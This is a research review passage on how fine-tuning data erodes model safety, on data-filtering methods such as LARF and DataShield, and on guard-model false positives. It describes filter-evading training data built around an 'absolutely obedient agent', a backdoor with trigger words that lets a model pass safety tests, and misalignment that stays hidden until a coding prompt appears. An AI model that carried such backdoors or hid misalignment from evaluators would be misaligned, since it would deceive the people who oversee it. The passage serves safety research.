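Filtering a small fine-tuning set is unlikely to make a model much worse at recognising harm, partly because it removes relatively little text. If a developer has 100,000 responses of 400 tokens each and deletes the 2% that are harmful, that removes 800,000 tokens. By comparison, Li and colleagues' best mixture contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text, and Wang and colleagues used 115 million tokens that were at least possibly toxic. The base model's pretraining data will also have contained plenty of harmful text, unless its makers filtered that out too. Reflection, for example, removed sexual content from its pretraining data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

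For the same reason, filtering fine-tuning data can't make a model ignorant in the way O'Brien and colleagues did. Deleting a dangerous protocol from that data keeps the model from learning it during fine-tuning, but doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining.

Small amounts of data affect how a model responds much more than how well it recognises harmful text. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a hundred harmful examples were enough to undo most of the safety training. Keeping harmful responses as ordinary training targets to improve recognition would therefore risk a large and well-documented harm for a small and uncertain gain.

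A developer can usefully keep harmful text that the model reads but doesn't learn to write. Ordinary SFT provides such text when it pairs a harmful prompt with a good refusal. Prompt filters delete these pairs, and the all-safe rule discards most of the hardest prompts. Losing these pairs and prompts is a greater concern than losing the harmful responses.

Masking harmful responses instead of deleting them often makes no difference, because when the entire response is harmful and nothing follows it, the model has no later tokens to learn from. Masking can help only when safe text comes after the harmful part, as in a longer conversation. Chen and colleagues' format provides this text by adding an explanation after the harmful answer. Weighting tokens by guard score instead gives the model something to learn from the unsafe tokens themselves.

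Wang and colleagues tested masking in fine-tuning, though on names instead of harmful text. They trained OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and excluded the authors' names from the loss. Compared with ordinary training, masking reduced the share of answers containing a name from 34.3% to 4.1%, and the share that were completely correct from 28.2% to 20.8%. The model still learned many of the facts, but fewer than with ordinary training.

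The main exception is a model whose job is to classify harm. A guard model or moderation tool needs harmful text in its fine-tuning inputs, and a safety filter would remove the examples it has to learn from. For general chatbots, the filtering experiments described earlier compared how often the trained models gave harmful responses, but didn't test how well they recognised harm. Running a moderation test on the same models, trained on filtered and unfiltered data, would show whether filtering weakens that ability.

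## Training data that passes the filter and still makes a model less safe

A guard model labels a response by its content, but the model being trained also learns from features that have little to do with harm, such as the response's format or opening words. An example can therefore be harmless under any hazard list and still make the trained model more willing to answer harmful requests. Such an example is not a false negative, because the guard model labeled it correctly.

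### Ordinary instruction data

Qi and colleagues reported the effect in 2023, alongside their experiments with harmful examples. They fine-tuned two chat models on the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly, and one of them on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset of questions and answers about images. They gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful instructions. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4 rated most harmful on a five-point scale.

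| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

A single pass over each dataset caused these increases. The team suggests that the model forgets some of its safety training, or that learning to be helpful makes it less likely to refuse. The damage depends on the training settings as well as the data, and was generally worse with higher learning rates and smaller batches.

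Qi and colleagues also wrote data designed to get past a filter. In ten short examples, the assistant takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation service nor the team's own GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate on test prompts that addressed it by this identity rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 87.3% after ten passes over the examples. A person reading the examples would probably be suspicious, so a guard model with a rule against training for total obedience might catch them, but the usual hazard lists have no such rule.

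### Which harmless examples do the damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. They removed explicitly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly by keyword, then ranked the rest by their similarity to known harmful examples. One ranking compares the model's internal activations. The other compares gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model's weights. If $g(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$, a small training step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss on another example $z'$ by about

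$$\eta \, g(z) \cdot g(z')$$

If a recipe and a harmful answer have gradients that point in similar directions, training on the recipe also makes the harmful answer more likely. The team's score is the similarity to the average gradient for harmful answers, minus the similarity to the average gradient for refusals:

$$\text{score}(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{refuse}}$$

The second term turned out to be essential. Without it, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked ones.

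The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on different sets of 100 examples and tested each resulting model on 520 harmful requests. Random Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 13.0%. Examples chosen by their activations gave 71.0%, higher than the 65.8% from the openly harmful examples in PureBad.

Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics. To test the effect of format, He and colleagues rewrote the responses in 100 random examples as lists. The attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This may be because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, and the list examples train the model to begin with "1." instead of an apology. Reformatting a response as a list is unlikely to change a guard model's label.

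Training on 100 random GSM8K mathematics problems had a similar effect, with an attack success rate of 41.0%. This makes it more plausible that the arithmetic itself lowered the safety score in the earlier experiment with filtered GSM8K data. Training on the 100 problems with the lowest gradient scores gave an attack success rate of only 19.4%, and mathematics accuracy was 19.2%, compared with 21.0% for the random problems.

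### LARF

Gradients are slow to compute and become noisy for long responses. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF; Li, Li and colleagues, July 2025) instead uses activations from a single layer. The method has three steps.

1. **Find the layer that most affects refusals.** The team strengthens or weakens each layer by 10% or 20% and counts how many of 110 harmless but alarming requests, such as how to "kill time", the model refuses. It picks the layer where the count changes most, which is the 13th in Llama 3 8B.
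2. **Build two reference points.** The references are 100 harmful instructions, five from each of 20 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Averaging the layer's activations at the end of each text gives $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the harmful answers and $r_{\text{safe}}$ for the refusals.
3. **Score the fine-tuning data.** An example with activation $r$ gets the score

$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

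where the cosine measures how closely two activations point in the same direction. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores.

The ranking does separate riskier examples from safer ones. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39.0%. The rate was 18.5% after training on 1,000 random examples and 0% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. Of the 1,000 responses ranked riskiest for this model, 872 were point-by-point answers, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 in the dataset. The riskiest responses were also about two and a half times as long as average.

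A developer would normally remove the worst examples and train on the rest. To test this, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three specialised datasets and removed the riskiest 2,000. The table compares this with a random baseline, using attack success rates judged by GPT-4o on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests chosen because fine-tuned models often answer them.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B, random → LARF | Llama 3.1 8B, random → LARF | Qwen2.5 7B, random → LARF |
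|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder (programming) | 28.00% → 22.00% | 14.50% → 10.25% | 37.50% → 31.50% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 29.25% → 28.75% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 25.75% → 20.50% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 18.75% → 18.00% | 14.50% → 14.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 4 to 6 points in four of the nine cases and by less than one point in the others. The reductions were most consistent on Magicoder, where about a quarter of the answers are point by point. The other two datasets contain very few such answers, so there may have been less for LARF to find. Task scores stayed within 0.7 points of the random baseline.

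### DataShield

DataShield, from June 2026, also looks for a direction in the model's activations but compares each training response with what the model would have written. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, start with 100 harmful prompts from PureBad, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Let $h(x,y)$ be the average activation at one layer over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The compliance direction is

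$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i, y_i^{\text{harmful}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i, y_i^{\text{refusal}})$$

The method uses the layer where the two kinds of response are most clearly separated, and rescales $v$ to length 1. For a fine-tuning example with prompt $x$ and response $y'$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \big(h(x,y') - h(x,y)\big)\cdot v$$

where $y$ is the model's own response to the same prompt. A high score means that the dataset's response lies further in the compliant direction than the model's own, so training on it should push the model that way. Generating a response to every prompt would be slow, so in practice the team replaces $h(x,y)$ with the activation at the prompt's last token. Scoring 10,000 examples then takes half an hour on one GPU.

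The team drew 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly and removed the riskiest 20% of each set. The table lists attack success rates on DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI, in that order.

| Model | Dataset | Untouched model | Trained on all 10,000 | Riskiest 2,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.75 / 3.50 / 5.86 | 23.75 / 21.50 / 14.83 | 14.25 / 5.50 / 6.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.75 / 3.50 / 5.86 | 79.00 / 77.50 / 70.69 | 60.00 / 56.50 / 40.69 |
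| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.00 / 9.50 / 7.93 | 61.75 / 47.50 / 34.48 | 32.50 / 14.50 / 10.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.00 / 9.50 / 7.93 | 80.50 / 80.00 / 59.66 | 47.00 / 37.50 / 17.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.50 / 6.50 / 10.69 | 61.75 / 51.50 / 51.38 | 26.75 / 12.50 / 11.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly | 9.50 / 6.50 / 10.69 | 78.50 / 83.50 / 76.21 | 51.25 / 48.00 / 37.59 |

DataShield reduced the damage in every case. With Alpaca, it brought Llama 3 almost back to its original safety. With Dolly, all three models still answered about half of the DirectHarm4 requests after filtering. The experiment did not include a run with 2,000 random examples removed, but having less data probably doesn't explain the gains. GradSafe, another selection method, removed the same number of examples from Llama 3.1's Alpaca data and lowered the DirectHarm4 rate by only 3.5 points.

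The three unfiltered figures for Qwen2.5 on Dolly are identical to those for a different filtering method on Llama 3, which suggests a copying error. Llama Guard 3 also judged all the responses, so the exact rates depend on its errors.

Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had moved the model towards compliance, though harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate in its activations. This agrees with the earlier evidence from code-writing models.

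### Llama Guard's ranking of the same examples

DataShield compares its ranking of training examples with that of a content-based filter, Llama Guard 3 8B, which ranked the same datasets by $p_{\text{unsafe}}$. Each model trained on only the 1,000 riskiest or the 1,000 safest examples under one of the two rankings. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4.

| Model and dataset | Random | Llama Guard: riskiest / safest | DataShield: riskiest / safest |
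|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 36.75% | 43.75% / 18.75% | 63.75% / 1.50% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 37.00% | 82.50% / 66.75% | 91.00% / 2.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 26.25% | 40.25% / 18.75% | 47.00% / 0.75% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 21.50% | 40.75% / 55.25% | 84.75% / 3.25% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 26.25% | 44.25% / 27.50% | 45.50% / 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 26.75% | 80.00% / 51.00% | 83.50% / 10.20% |

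Llama Guard did better than the paper's description of such filters suggests. In all six cases, fine-tuning on the examples it rated riskiest reduced safety more than fine-tuning on random ones, and on Qwen2.5 the reduction was nearly as large as with DataShield's riskiest examples. This may be partly because the datasets aren't entirely harmless. One example that DataShield ranked as risky explains how to fake a fever by holding a thermometer near a lightbulb.

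Llama Guard is weaker at the safe end of the ranking. Fine-tuning on the Dolly examples it ranked safest still produced attack success rates of 51% to 67%. These rates are well above the paper's random baseline, but that baseline may be unusually low. In LARF's similar experiments, 1,000 random Dolly examples gave rates of 50.5% to 55.25%. By that comparison, Llama Guard's safest examples were about as damaging as a random sample, or somewhat worse. A low $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is evidently a poor predictor of whether training on an example will preserve refusals.

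Neither paper uses Llama Guard with a threshold to filter the data and then trains on what remains. The comparison therefore shows how well Llama Guard's scores rank the examples, but not how much safer a model would be if a developer deleted the few it labels unsafe.

### Why an example has no fixed effect

Zhang and colleagues point out that the same dataset can damage one model severely and another hardly at all. After training on 10,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen2.5's attack success rate on DirectHarm4 rose by 52 points and Llama 3's by 11. ("Hardly at all" is generous, since Llama 3's rate on HarmBench rose from 3.5% to 21.5%.)

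A guard model gives an example the same label no matter which model the developer is training. If the damage an example does depends on the model, no single label can be right for all models. A long list of holiday ideas might be safe to keep when training Llama 3 but worth removing when training Qwen2.5.

The difference between models also varies. With only 1,000 random Alpaca examples, Llama 3 had the higher attack success rate, 36.75% against 26.25% for Qwen2.5. Variation between runs may explain some of this, but the amount of data and the training settings probably matter too.

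These results don't rule out a ranking that works reasonably well across models. He et al. chose 100 Alpaca examples using Llama 2 7B and then trained other models on them. The attack success rate on Llama 3 8B was 57.0% after training on the selected examples, compared with 25.9% after training on random ones. On Gemma 7B, the rates were 49.3% and 34.2%. Some examples are evidently riskier for many models. A shared ranking could help find them, but the right number to remove would still depend on the model.

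### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in situations unrelated to that task. The best-known version uses a dataset by Betley and colleagues in which an assistant responds to programming requests with insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reuses the dataset and reports that its test prompts mostly involve Python web applications.

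*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using the same recipe. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment. Training on insecure code lowered the score in all four models.

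The effect is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the original model's activations on a test question could help predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. So the outcome again depends partly on the original model.

Mixing in harmless data can hide the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 after training on various mixtures of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on the standard questions at every mixture. When the researchers added a system prompt about coding, it gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as the share of insecure code grew. The GPT models followed a similar pattern.

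A guard model would probably keep most of this code, because the requests are innocent and a careless database query doesn't encourage a crime. This is a guess, since none of these papers describes running a guard model over the dataset. But the flaws are in the text, and a filter that looks for them could find at least some. *Inoculation Prompting* uses GPT-4o to score how insecure a piece of code is, and a developer could run a similar check over training data. The gap comes from what the hazard list covers, so a wider list could also narrow it.

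### Traits that pass through filtered numbers

Subliminal learning is harder for a content filter to catch. A student model acquires a trait from a teacher by training on data with no apparent connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first described it, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

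1. A system prompt gives the teacher a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 number sequences. A filter rejects anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
3. A fresh copy of the same model trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the system prompt. A control copy trains on sequences from a teacher with no added trait.
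4. The researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

The effects were largest for politicians. A Qwen2.5 7B student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured politicians also refused fewer questions about politicians than the controls, which refused about 20–25% of them.

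The team trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from the control teacher's. Its AUC was 0.53, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. A stronger classifier might find a pattern, but a guard model that screens for harmful content would have nothing to flag in a list of numbers.

However, Van der Weijden and colleagues found that the effect was strong in Qwen2.5, weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen2.5, for some animals, training on numbers from a teacher model that favored the animal made the student favor it less. Traits also transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers.

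Cloud and colleagues reported that the teacher and student must come from the same base model, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) adds evidence for this. Its teacher, a version of Qwen3.6 trained to count letters, answered 11,000 unrelated Alpaca prompts. A student that started as the same Qwen3.6 model improved at letter counting by 16.8 points after training on these answers. A Nemotron student trained on Qwen3.6 answers scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although direct training on letter counting raised the same model to 80.9%.

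Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning also depends on the training method. The rank sets how many weights LoRA adds to the model. In their tests on Qwen2.5, a student's preference for wolves peaked at 50.4% at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512, close to the original model's 8.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context, since removing the default system prompt during testing reduced the rank-32 result to 12.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

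LoRA may not explain every case. The effect also appeared in the original experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were trained through OpenAI's service. Nief and colleagues say that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, while *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes it as training all the weights. If that description is right, LoRA can't explain the effect in those models.

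For a developer who uses synthetic data, the main risk is a teacher that is a modified copy of the student's base model. SafeChain's 70-billion-parameter teacher is not a modified copy of its smaller students' base models. When a model trains on its own unprompted answers, it already has whatever traits the answers might carry. The replications mostly concern preferences and skills. Cloud and colleagues also studied the transfer of misalignment, but van der Weijden and colleagues didn't repeat that part.

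### What a content filter still prevents

None of these experiments shows that removing openly harmful examples is useless. Per example, such data is far more damaging than ordinary instruction data. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's harmful response rate to 80.0%, while one pass over the full Alpaca dataset raised it to 16.1%. He and colleagues found 100 harmless examples that were as damaging as PureBad, but only by searching for the worst ones, so a developer who picks 100 examples at random is unlikely to get that set.

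Other measures have to deal with the damage from harmless data. Adding refusals to the training data reduces it. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate after training was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, still well above the 5.5% measured before training. The LARF team recommends combining its filter with safer training methods, because filtering alone can't fully prevent the damage.

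Testing the finished model can reveal damage from any cause, but it can also miss problems that a filter might catch. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 refusals and 100 harmful examples whose prompts ended with three "magic words". The model gave harmful responses to only 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, so it could have passed a safety test. With the three words added, the rate was 63.3%. A tester who didn't know the words would probably miss the problem, but a good guard model could have found the harmful answers in the training data.

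## What filters remove from harmless material on sensitive topics

A guard model with few false positives overall can still delete much of the harmless text on one topic. Suppose that a fine-tuning set has 100,000 safe responses, including 1,000 about sexual health. The guard model wrongly flags 5% of the whole set but 40% of the responses on sexual health. (These are invented rates, not measurements.)

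| Topic | Before filtering | Deleted | After filtering | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual health | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 4,600 | 94,400 | 4.6% |
| All responses | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |

The overall rate hides the loss because it is an average weighted by size. If topic $t$ makes up a share $w_t$ of the safe responses and the guard model flags a fraction $f_t$ of them, the overall rate is

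$$f = \sum_t w_t f_t$$

Sexual health makes up 1% of the responses, so it adds only 0.4 points to the overall 5% flag rate. If the guard model flagged every response on the topic, the overall rate would rise only to 5.6%. Checking 200 random responses by hand doesn't help much either, since only about two would be on sexual health.

SafeChain's all-safe rule, which keeps a prompt only if all five of its answers pass the guard model, would increase the loss. If the guard model's errors are independent, only $0.6^5$, or about 8%, of the sexual health prompts would pass, compared with 79% of the other prompts. If it makes the same mistake on every answer to a given prompt, 60% of the sexual health prompts would pass. The true figure is probably between 8% and 60%.

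Published error rates show that a classifier can wrongly flag a much larger share of harmless material in some kinds of data than in others. Meta reports a false positive rate for Llama Guard 3 of 4.0% on English responses but 17.6% on responses that involve tools such as web search. Tool use isn't a sensitive topic, but a developer who relied on the first figure would badly underestimate how much harmless tool-use data the filter removes.

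### Harmless prompts that look harmful

To find false positives, researchers write harmless prompts that contain alarming words. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, according to *Safety for Whom?*. OR-Bench and PHTest serve a similar purpose. PHTest, for example, includes a question about how to kill a mosquito.

Guard models tend to flag harmless prompts on sensitive topics more often than ordinary harmless text. *PGuard* (2026) introduces several versions of a guard model, which wrongly flagged 6% to 15% of prompts on average across XSTest and OR-Bench, but only 4% to 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. Two other models, NExT-Guard and SIREN, flagged 17% and 22% respectively across XSTest and OR-Bench.

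In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compare 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on the prompts that PHTest's annotators considered harmless. The table shows eleven of them. The F1 score is an average over six other datasets that mix safe and unsafe text. The last column gives the gap between a guard model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Guard model | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 on mixed datasets | Calibration error |
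|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 | 16.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2.5% | 35.3 | 19.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8 | 12.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10.2% | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9 | 8.8 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 19.7% | 83.2 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 | 13.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8 | 10.9 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3 | 11.8 |
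| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 | 25.8 |

The lowest rates are misleading. Two of Google's ShieldGemma models seem to flag very little text of any kind at the standard threshold, which would explain their poor F1 scores. Llama Guard 3 is a more useful case, but *RealGuard* (2026) reports that it caught only 54% of the harmful responses across five sets.

Granite Guardian 2B has the opposite problem. In *Shape it Up!*, version 3.1 was the better filter because it missed only 3% of the harmful examples. (Lek and colleagues give the version they tested as both 3.1 and 3.0.) A guard model that flags most text with alarming words will miss little harm. The data in *Shape it Up!* consisted of school mathematics and openly harmful answers, so the filter had hardly any harmless sensitive text to delete by mistake.

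Results also change with the test. *TRACE* compares 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning traces and responses, and finds that the ShieldGemma models wrongly flag far more than they miss. WildGuard flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless PHTest prompts, but in *TRACE* it missed more than it wrongly flagged. All these figures are averages over mixed prompts, so they don't give separate results for health, crime and self-harm.

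### What LLaDA-Guard does differently

Most guard models read a text and predict the label. LLaDA-Guard instead measures which label better explains the text:

1. The model hides about 15% of the tokens in the text that it is judging.
2. It predicts the hidden tokens twice, once with the label "unsafe" in view and once with "safe".
3. It repeats this with three different sets of hidden tokens and averages the results.

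If $x$ is the text, the score is

$$s = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

and the guard model flags the text if $s$ is above zero. The hope is that every word will count. In the mosquito question, "kill" may fit the unsafe label better, but "mosquito" should fit the safe one.

Lek and colleagues report that their method reduces "over-defense", meaning false alarms on harmless text. LLaDA-Guard does produce fewer false alarms than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which have similar F1 scores, but five of the twelve models it was compared with flagged fewer harmless PHTest prompts. The team also compared the method with ordinary label prediction by the same trained model, and their method had a higher F1 on all five datasets tested. PHTest wasn't one of them, so it is unclear how much the new scoring method reduces false alarms.

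LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts in NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, though the latter amounts to only 12 flagged prompts.

Calibration matters for filtering because a developer can recover wrongly flagged examples by raising the threshold only if their scores aren't too high. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average calibration error, but on the PHTest prompts, which are harmless but look dangerous, its error was 15.1 points, compared with 7.5 for Llama Guard 3.

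### Safe answers to unsafe prompts

Another test by Lek and colleagues is closer to filtering fine-tuning data. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. They asked the guard models to judge only the response, so the labels should not have changed.

| Guard model | Rise in share of responses flagged when the prompt is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 points |
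| WildGuard | 30.8 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 points |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 points |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 points |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 points |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 points |
| ShieldGemma | 0 points |

NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate input formats for judging prompts and responses, which largely avoids the problem.

A response filter with the same fault, used on training data, would delete good replies to disturbing messages, such as a calm reply that suggests a helpline to someone who wants to hurt themselves. The test doesn't give separate results for self-harm, so it is uncertain how many of these replies would be lost.

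### Text about a harm and text that does harm

Many false positives come from confusing the subject of a text with its purpose. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with three labels for web pages. Safe pages have nothing to do with the listed harms. Topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it. Toxic pages promote a harm or help someone cause it.

| Harm | Topical | Toxic |
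|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | recovery programmes, clinical guidelines on eating disorders | pro-anorexia communities, romantic accounts of suicide methods |
| Sexual content | clinical information on sexual health | graphic material about exploitation |
| Hate and violence | a history of riots and protests | endorsements of terrorism |
| Illegal activities | debates on drug policy | detailed guides to financial fraud |

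A filter with only two labels has to class topical pages (informative pages on sensitive subjects) as either harmless or harmful. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label a million pages from C4, and it labeled 6.8% as topical and 2.1% as toxic. A filter that deleted both kinds would remove about three topical pages for every toxic one.

GPT-4o made this distinction fairly well overall but was less accurate on some subjects. On 491 pages that experts had labelled, 87% of the pages it labelled toxic really were toxic. For self-harm the figure was only 59%, but only 12 of the self-harm pages were toxic, so this amounts to roughly seven wrong labels out of seventeen. Precision was 73% for hate and violence, where the team attributes the errors to pages that only report a hateful statement or violent incident. HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels, made the same kind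 of mistake.

Filters sometimes remove harmless text because the hazard list itself covers it. Most of Llama Guard 3's crime definitions cover text that supports the crime, but its definition of child sexual exploitation also covers responses that "describe" abuse. Read literally, this includes a survivor's account or a guide that helps parents recognise abuse. A guard model that flags such text is following its policy, so a developer who wants to keep the text would need to change the policy.

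Changing the policy may not be enough, though. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested models with different written criteria for unsafe text. One criterion allowed requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure, but some models blocked them anyway.

The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) found that its guard model sometimes flagged figurative uses of phrases such as "burn it down" and educational questions on sensitive subjects. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that a closed system blocked anatomy homework and historical analysis that quoted slurs. Some of GLiGuard's apparent false positives may not be mistakes, because the prompts asked about lethal methods or covert poisoning and the benchmark's safe labels for them were debatable.

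### Which people disappear from filtered text

The best-known early evidence comes from C4, whose makers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the result, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that such lists suppress non-pornographic text from queer people, sex educators and sex workers. *Data Caricatures* (2025) adds that C4's list removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, the variety of English spoken by many Black Americans.

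A word list can't take context into account. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found that in a set of historical newspapers, one insult on the list always referred to female dogs or other animals.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each sample and grouped them by gender and origin. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is the paper's term for people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries.

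| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| FastText hate classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| HateBase slur list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
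| similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The first five filters screen for harm, and for each of them one of the two groups of women had the largest loss, though the difference was negligible for Perspective API. The last two filters screen for quality by comparing pages with Wikipedia or with pages that Reddit users recommended. They removed far more text overall, and men lost more than women. The claim that filtering disadvantages women therefore applies only to the harm filters.

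C4's word list also has a modest effect on the whole dataset, reducing women's share of mentions from about 21.5% to 21.2%. However, women in some occupations lost more mentions than others. Among Western women, pornographic actors lost the most. Some of the removed text about them may have been explicit, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss was a mistake.

Modern guard models show similar gaps between groups. Stranisci and colleagues ran three of them on Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a region. The table gives the percentage of sentences each model flagged.

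| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| men | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| women | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| cisgender people | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| transgender people | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Western Europe | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Central America | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

These percentages come only from sentences that at least one of four older filters had already flagged, so they are much higher than they would be for ordinary text. They aren't false positive rates, because some of the sentences were harmful. Text about women on the web includes a lot of advertising for pornography and sex work, which could explain part of the difference. The figures for Central America are so high that a batch of similar pages may have caused them.

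The team also asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, so this result doesn't mean that 91.3% of all flags are wrong. The students also weighed the harm of removing a sentence against the harm of keeping it, rather than judging whether it broke a rule. For example, they kept some advertisements for escorts so that sex workers would remain visible in the data. Llama Guard 3's policy forbids text that encourages prostitution, so flagging such an advertisement may be correct under that policy.

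Their other reasons for keeping sentences are more relevant to a developer of a general chatbot. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information, including one on how doctors examine warts, and 16 as first-person testimony.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) finds that rewriting prompts in some marginalised dialects substantially changed the verdicts of text filters for image generators, while typing errors of a similar size had little effect. Rewriting prompts in Indian English also had almost no effect, so unfamiliar grammar alone doesn't seem to be the cause. These filters are not guard language models, which may behave differently.

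### Whether the loss reaches the trained model

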